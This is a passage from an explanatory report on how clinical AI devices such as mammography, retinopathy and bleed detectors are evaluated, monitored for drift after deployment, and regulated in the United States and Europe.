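A rough calculation shows how this affects the choice. Suppose 100 people have retinopathy that needs a specialist. If 55 of them go for a yearly examination and the doctor catches 73% of cases, 40 people get a diagnosis from someone who can treat them. Now suppose a clinic offers the AI test at an ordinary appointment and 90 of the 100 attend. At a sensitivity of 87%, the test flags 78 of them, and if 64% of those go on to a specialist, 50 reach treatment. The AI comes out ahead even though it loses more than a third of the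 people it flags. (The attendance of 90 is invented, and the 64% comes from young people, who may behave differently.)

Withholding a good device does harm, and MASAI gives an idea of how much. At the trial's detection rates, radiologists screening 100,000 women without the AI would miss about 140 cancers that they would have found with it. Some of the women with missed cancers would probably die as a result, though no trial has yet measured the effect on deaths. A regulator who demanded proof of fewer deaths before allowing the software would have to accept those missed cancers for years.

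The same reasoning does not justify using a weak device. A hospital that went without Epic's original sepsis model lost little, because the model mostly flagged patients who were already being treated.

### Does narrowness deserve the credit?

In these successes, the task was bounded, the researchers chose their measures of success before they had the results, and they tested the AI on new patients instead of old records. Staff could replace poor images. In MASAI and the IDx-DR trial, the researchers also learned what had happened to patients the AI classified as healthy, using a cancer registry in Sweden for MASAI and the reading center in Wisconsin for IDx-DR. Many hospitals that use AI never collect that information.

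Comparing equally narrow systems that work under other conditions helps separate the effect of narrowness from the effect of these conditions. IDx-DR had the same task in both countries, yet the share of patients with a result fell from 96% to 63% when staff could not retake photographs or widen pupils. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* tested several algorithms for the same task in India and found sensitivities from 59.7% to 97.7% and specificities from 14.3% to 96.0%. A program with a specificity of 14.3% flags about 86 of every 100 healthy people. The older mammography software associated with worse readings by radiologists was as narrow as Transpara, and so was the Scottish program whose flags tripled after a machine upgrade.

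Although a narrow task is not enough on its own, it makes the other conditions much easier to meet. The MASAI researchers had to count cases of one disease, which a biopsy can confirm and a registry records. A system that can answer any medical question is harder to test. Goh and colleagues, whose trial found no clear benefit from a language model, had to rely on physicians' answers to written cases. A hospital could in principle use a general model for a single task and test it as thoroughly as Transpara was tested, but the trial would support only that use.

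A narrow model that performs well on past records, as Sepsis Watch did in Ohio, may not improve care. The MASAI trial could test for an improvement because it compared two ways of running a whole service, including the radiologists and the rule for assigning them.

PRAIM suggests that not all of the conditions are essential. It used five makes of machine, and Vara updated its product ten times during the study, including three changes to the underlying models. But Vara had set its thresholds using data representative of German screening and monitored the AI's output throughout, and two radiologists read every mammogram. These safeguards may have made up for the lack of the uniform equipment and fixed software used in Sweden.

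The updates also make it unclear how long a trial result stays valid. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara. In Norway, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of* compared it with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one, but it was no better on interval cancers. Under the Swedish rules, more women with cancer would get a second reader, which is probably an improvement. But MASAI's final results came almost five years after the first woman joined, and a maker that updates its software as often as Vara did could release dozens of versions in that time.

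## Can monitoring and updates close the gap?

A trial result holds for one version of a product in the hospitals that took part. To find out whether a bleeding detector still works two years and several updates later, someone has to monitor it in use. One way is to compare its outputs with confirmed diagnoses, which measures its error rate directly but takes a long time. The other is to look for changes in the scans it receives and the scores it produces, which can reveal a problem within days but can't show whether the detector is making more errors than before.

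### How many diagnoses does it take?

Suppose a detector's sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80%. The number of ill patients a hospital needs in order to notice is

n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁)]²,

where p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a fall of this size. The answer is 86 patients.

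Finding those 86 ill patients is the expensive part, because the hospital has to learn the diagnosis of people the detector did not flag in order to find the cases it missed. If 1% of patients are ill, the hospital has to follow up about 8,600 people.

| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Ill patients needed | People to follow up if 7% are ill | People to follow up if 1% are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24 | 340 | 2,400 |
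| 80% | 86 | 1,230 | 8,600 |
| 85% | 316 | 4,510 | 31,600 |

A hospital that sees 40 such patients a year would need more than two years to detect the fall to 80%, and nearly eight years to detect a fall to 85%. By then the maker would probably have replaced the software. Checking more often doesn't help much, because a monthly test with a 5% false alarm rate would have a 46% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year.

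A fall in the detector's sensitivity is hard to notice if only flagged patients are checked, which is the easy option because most of them get further tests anyway. Suppose 10 patients in 1,000 are ill and the detector wrongly flags 99 healthy ones. If its sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, it correctly flags 8 patients instead of 9, and the share of flags that are correct drops only from 8.3% to 7.5%.

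Monitoring takes less work in radiology because a radiologist already reads every scan and writes a report. A hospital can compare a bleed detector's results with those reports within hours, and *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* describes using language models to do the comparison. But the comparison leaves out bleeds that both the radiologist and the detector miss, so it overstates the detector's sensitivity. The error grows if the radiologist relies on the detector and so overlooks more of the bleeds it misses. If the detector catches 80 of 100 bleeds and the radiologist finds 14 of the other 20, the reports contain 94 bleeds, and the detector's sensitivity appears to be 85% instead of 80%.

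### Watching inputs and outputs

A hospital can detect some problems quickly without any diagnoses. If a detector normally flags 10% of scans and an equipment upgrade raises this to 30%, as few as 24 scans can be enough to reveal the change. The jump in Grampian after the mammography upgrade was roughly like this. A hospital can also track missing data, which in Kopanitsa's four systems increased before or alongside the loss of calibration.

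The same method would not detect the fall in sensitivity in the example above, because the detector would flag 107 patients in 1,000 instead of 108. When a disease is rare, the number of flags depends almost entirely on how many healthy patients are flagged. Counting flags therefore detects an increase in false alarms much better than an increase in missed cases, which are usually more dangerous.

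A new scanner may change every image without causing any extra errors, so a hospital that switched the detector off whenever its inputs changed would sometimes lose a working tool. It makes more sense to use the fast check on inputs to decide when to do the slower check against confirmed diagnoses. After an upgrade, for example, staff could confirm the diagnoses of a few hundred patients instead of waiting for the yearly review.

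Someone then has to act on what monitoring finds. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on deployed models, found that monitoring was more useful when hospitals had linked it to a way of correcting the problem, such as a second reading of the affected scans or recalibration. Marcus Schabacker, who leads the patient safety nonprofit ECRI, advises hospitals to decide, before buying a device, who has the authority to take it offline, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). The article adds that someone must also decide when the device is safe to use again.

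### How many hospitals monitor their models?

In 2024, only 58.1% of US hospitals in a national sample monitored their models after launch, and most of these had no way to detect drift continuously, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026). The 58.1% figure comes from *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which analyzed a survey by the American Hospital Association.

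*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), the government's account of the same survey, shows that the 58% figure covers only hospitals already using predictive AI. Of those hospitals, 58% had evaluated or monitored all or most of their models after launch, another 20% had done so for some or a few, and 18% did not know. Very few reported no monitoring at all. The published questionnaire has no question about drift detection, so the claim that most hospitals lacked it does not come from the survey.

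The survey answers probably overstate how closely hospitals monitor their models. A hospital that checked each model only once after launch could truthfully answer "all models". Usually one person, typically the chief information officer, answered for the whole hospital, and about half of the hospitals did not respond. Nearly a fifth of those that did respond could not say whether anyone checks their models, so any checks there seem unlikely to be guiding decisions.

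The survey also covered only models that display results in or through the electronic record system, including ones for billing and scheduling, so it is better evidence about tools like Epic's sepsis predictor than about cleared scan readers. Scan readers are now common. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 55% of hospitals used AI to help interpret images in 2025 and 69% used some form of predictive AI.

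Hospitals with fewer resources monitor their predictive AI less. Among hospitals that use it, 47% of critical access hospitals, which are small and remote, had monitored all or most of their models, compared with 61% of other hospitals. The gap between independent hospitals and members of larger groups was wider.

| 2024 | Independent hospitals | Hospitals in a larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Used predictive AI | 37% | 86% |
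| Of these, monitored all or most models | 38% | 62% |
| Used predictive AI without reporting that they monitored most of it | 23% | 33% |

The last row multiplies the share of hospitals that used predictive AI by the share of those users that did not report monitoring most of it. Poorly monitored AI is more common in the larger groups, contrary to the usual picture of a digital divide. Independent hospitals are worse at monitoring, but they use much less AI. This could change as adoption spreads, but in 2025 Richwine and colleagues still found that independent hospitals, and those in the most deprived areas, were less likely to use predictive AI.

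Money is only part of the explanation, though. Among for-profit hospitals, 81% reported monitoring, compared with 56% of non-profit hospitals and 48% of those owned by local or state governments.

### Approving updates in advance

When monitoring finds a fault, the maker may need to change the model. In the United States, a company that makes a significant change to a cleared device normally has to apply to the FDA again, which can leave a known fault in place for months. A predetermined change control plan avoids the delay by getting approval for certain changes in advance. For the bleeding detector, it would work like this:

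1. The company lists the changes it wants to be able to make, such as retraining the detector on images from new makes of scanner.
2. It writes a protocol stating which data it will use, how it will keep training and test scans apart, and what a new version must achieve. One requirement might be a sensitivity of at least 90% on every make of scanner.
3. It assesses the risks of each change and of several changes together.
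4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device and authorises both.
5. The company later retrains the detector and runs the tests. If the new version passes, the company can release it and tell hospitals what has changed. If the version fails, the company cannot release it under the plan.
6. A change outside the plan, such as teaching the software to find skull fractures, needs a new application.

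An early example is Caption Guidance, which helps staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 with a plan for future changes. Congress gave such plans an explicit legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI devices two years later. Conteh and colleagues describe the plans as still in early implementation.

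These plans are an improvement for devices that need regular repair. Vara changed its underlying models three times during the German screening study, and requiring a separate application for each change would discourage companies from fixing small faults. But a plan only speeds up the repair, and someone still has to find the fault. In Grampian, even with a prepared procedure for setting new thresholds after an equipment upgrade, Kheiron would still have needed the extra cancer cases to carry it out.

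The tests in a plan also need enough patients. A new version with a true sensitivity of 85% has about a one-in-ten chance of reaching 90% in a test with 100 ill patients. A company that tries several versions and releases the first to pass may therefore release one that passed by chance. A strict protocol can reduce this risk by requiring fresh test data and larger samples. A hospital that is slowly collecting its 86 ill patients must also start again after each release, because a different model assessed the earlier patients.

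### Makers or hospitals?

On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, including how to detect drift. It received more than 100 comments, and MedTech Dive reports that the main groups disagreed about who should do the monitoring.

Hospitals wanted device makers to do the monitoring. The American Hospital Association asked the FDA to require more of makers based on a device's risk, from periodic retesting to continuous surveillance. It argued that hospitals struggle to spot flaws in models they can't inspect, and that rural and critical access hospitals in particular may lack the staff to do so. The American College of Surgeons took a similar view. The hospital association also wanted adverse event reports to include risks specific to AI, because the existing categories are only malfunction, injury and death, according to RAPS's *Industry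 groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*.

Device companies replied that the existing rules are enough. Every maker already has to run a quality system, which includes collecting feedback, handling complaints and correcting faulty products. AdvaMed, a trade group, warned that duplicate requirements could harm patients and innovation. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association argued that locked models, which don't change by themselves, may carry less risk and may not need special monitoring after sale.

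The industry is right that one rule would not suit every product. Software that sharpens images does not need the same checks as software that decides who gets a second reader. But the industry's main argument has a serious gap, because complaint handling depends on users noticing a fault, and a gradual loss of accuracy seldom produces a complaint. Its point about locked models is even weaker, because changes around a model can affect its performance even when the model is locked. Nobody had changed Kopanitsa's four systems, and the version of Mia in Grampian stayed the same while its flag rate tripled.

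The hospitals' position also has a gap, because the association wanted the FDA to focus on diagnosis and treatment and leave out clinical decision support, the category under which hospitals used Epic's original sepsis model. Hospitals also have the diagnoses, which makers lack. A maker can see how its product behaves at hundreds of sites, but it can't count missed bleeds unless hospitals tell it which patients had bleeds. Makers could reasonably pay for the analysis while hospitals supply the outcomes, but neither side proposed taking on a large share of the cost.

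Patients asked for more openness. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, said that patients experience a device's errors as extra visits, extra tests and confusion about their care. Standard performance measures rarely include these burdens. Dan Noyes, a healthcare AI strategist who has a chronic illness, wanted companies to disclose when they update a model.

The FDA's steps since then have been mostly preparatory. Its discussion paper of August 2026 describes several ways to match monitoring to risk, but only for devices built on generative AI. The paper drew more than 500 comments (RAPS, *GenAI*), including some from patients, providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). For AI devices in general, ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that the agency had contracted it to help develop a way of evaluating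 them in use. In November Schabacker was still looking for hospitals to take part and gave no timetable.

The FDA already has a stronger tool under section 522 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets it order a maker to collect data on a device after sale. But Coleman and Pencina note in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) that the agency considers this authority limited and says it lacks the resources to use it much more widely.

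### Clearance that expires

Lee and colleagues found more recalls among devices without reported clinical validation. They have suggested that a clearance should lapse if the company does not produce confirming evidence within a set time. This rule would catch products that passed a small test before sale and then performed badly elsewhere. It would help much less with drift, because a device could pass in its third year and start to fail in its fourth.

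The rule would have a large effect if it required new trials. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) linked only 34 of those devices (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial, and 12 had posted results. The search probably missed some evidence, since the earlier review of 691 devices found 53 with prospective studies in their FDA summaries alone. Even so, most companies would have to start a trial from scratch, and some good products from small companies might disappear because nobody paid for a study.

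No regulator has tested such a rule on AI devices as a group, but there are partial precedents. NICE gave the skin cancer software DERM a three-year permission, and the evidence on darker skin is still limited. The FDA approves some drugs early on condition that the company runs trials to confirm the benefit later, and companies have often finished these trials late. A deadline therefore works only if the regulator is willing to remove a product that doctors already rely on. A milder rule might require a company to report sensitivity and specificity from several new hospitals, which would cost far less than a trial of patient outcomes.

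### Watching the unpredictable devices

Coleman and Pencina wrote their proposal for the Paragon Health Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation. They would leave most AI devices under the existing rules and concentrate on those that are unpredictable and can cause significant harm. They call a device unpredictable if it can give different outputs for the same input, either at once or after some time.

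They recommend two kinds of check. Devices that adapt to new data would regularly repeat the maker's original test, less often if the results stayed stable. Devices with randomness built into their programming would have their errors and other warning signs recorded during normal use, partly through the hospital's record system.

Repeating the original test is a sensible way to monitor a model that keeps learning, or one built on a language model that may describe the same scan differently on different days. It suits most current devices badly because, as Coleman notes in the later paper on generalization, the FDA has historically authorised locked models. A locked model will give the same answers each time it repeats the original test, even if the hospital has replaced every scanner. The test would reveal a faulty software update, but not the kind of drift that occurred in Grampian. Coleman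 and Pencina also allow for testing with a hospital's own data, which seems more valuable than repeating the original test.

The proposal's definition would also put many of the devices with the best-documented failures in the low-priority group. Epic's original sepsis model, for example, would fall there because its fixed weights make it about as predictable as software can be. The proposal has not yet been tried in practice, and it lists pilot projects among the next steps.

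### Checking each patient's image

Coleman's other proposal, Digital Similarity Analysis, concerns individual patients. Before a device analyzes an image, a separate program would compare the image with those the maker used for training and testing. If the image was very different, the physician could decide not to use the device, confirm its result by other means, or trust it less. The maker would keep its data confidential, and participation would be voluntary.

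It would catch unusual patients whom good average performance hides, such as someone with a rare anatomy, and it might also catch images from an unfamiliar scanner. After an upgrade like the one in Grampian, a sudden run of warnings could have alerted the clinic on the first day. Hospitals would not need to collect diagnoses, which makes the idea attractive for small ones.

But whether a scan looks unusual is an imperfect guide to whether the detector is wrong. In a hypothetical example, the program marks 100 of 2,000 scans as unusual, and the detector is wrong on 15 of those and on 95 of the other 1,900. Errors are three times as common among the unusual scans, but 95 of the 110 errors occur on scans that raised no warning. The method would also miss errors that the device learned from biased diagnoses, because images of the affected patients may look ordinary. Coleman presents the method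 as something to develop, and no test results show how it would perform in a hospital.

### Europe's duties on makers

European law already requires more regular monitoring than American law. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, makers must plan how they will collect data on a device after sale and, for all but the lowest-risk products, periodically update a safety report. They must also report a statistically significant increase in non-serious incidents or known side effects if the increase could change the balance of benefit and risk. This last duty is promising for AI because it concerns a rate instead of a single event. In principle, it covers a detector that used to miss one bleed in ten and now misses two in ten.

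In practice, the maker can report an increase in misses only if someone counts them. The AI Act goes further, placing duties on organisations that use high-risk AI as well as those that supply it, and requiring continued monitoring and incident reports. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices, so there is no record to judge them by. The older rules do seem to reveal some problems, since most AI devices with a European safety notice had no report in MAUDE. But a maker issues such a notice only after finding the fault, so the notices are poor evidence that European monitoring detects a gradual loss of accuracy.

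### Pooling the records

The most direct way to get enough confirmed cases is to pool them across hospitals. A hospital with 40 ill patients a year needs more than two years to collect 86 cases, but fifty such hospitals together would need about 16 days. Coleman and Pencina propose a shared registry in which hospitals that use the same device contribute totals, without patients' names or records, and the maker and the FDA receive warnings. The FDA would set the registry's goals, and hospitals, device makers and health-record companies would run it.

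A registry of this kind would catch a fault that affects every site, such as a bad update, far sooner than any hospital could alone. A local fault is harder to detect, because if sensitivity fell from 90% to 80% at one of the fifty hospitals, the combined figure would fall only to 89.8%. The registry would need to record the scanner, its software and the version of the model, so that analysts could compare sites with the same equipment. If several clinics had upgraded their mammography machines as Grampian did, comparing results by software version could have identified the cause even if each clinic had few cancers.

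In August, ECRI (2026) expanded its network for reporting device problems to include AI errors, and by November it had begun to receive reports. The network may bring in incidents that hospitals have no duty to report to the FDA. But like MAUDE, it depends on someone recognising an error and can't provide a failure rate.

Whether companies would join a full registry voluntarily is uncertain. Coleman and Pencina expect the fear of lawsuits to persuade them, because early warning prevents injuries. The same fear could keep them out, since a registry might produce the evidence that a patient's lawyer needs. Hospitals have a similar reason to hesitate, and they would have to do much of the work of confirming diagnoses. Part of that work is already done for diseases like breast cancer, because national registries record who became ill. A hospital would usually have to search its own records to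 find a missed bleed or sepsis caught late, and the hospitals least able to do this have too few cases to learn much on their own.
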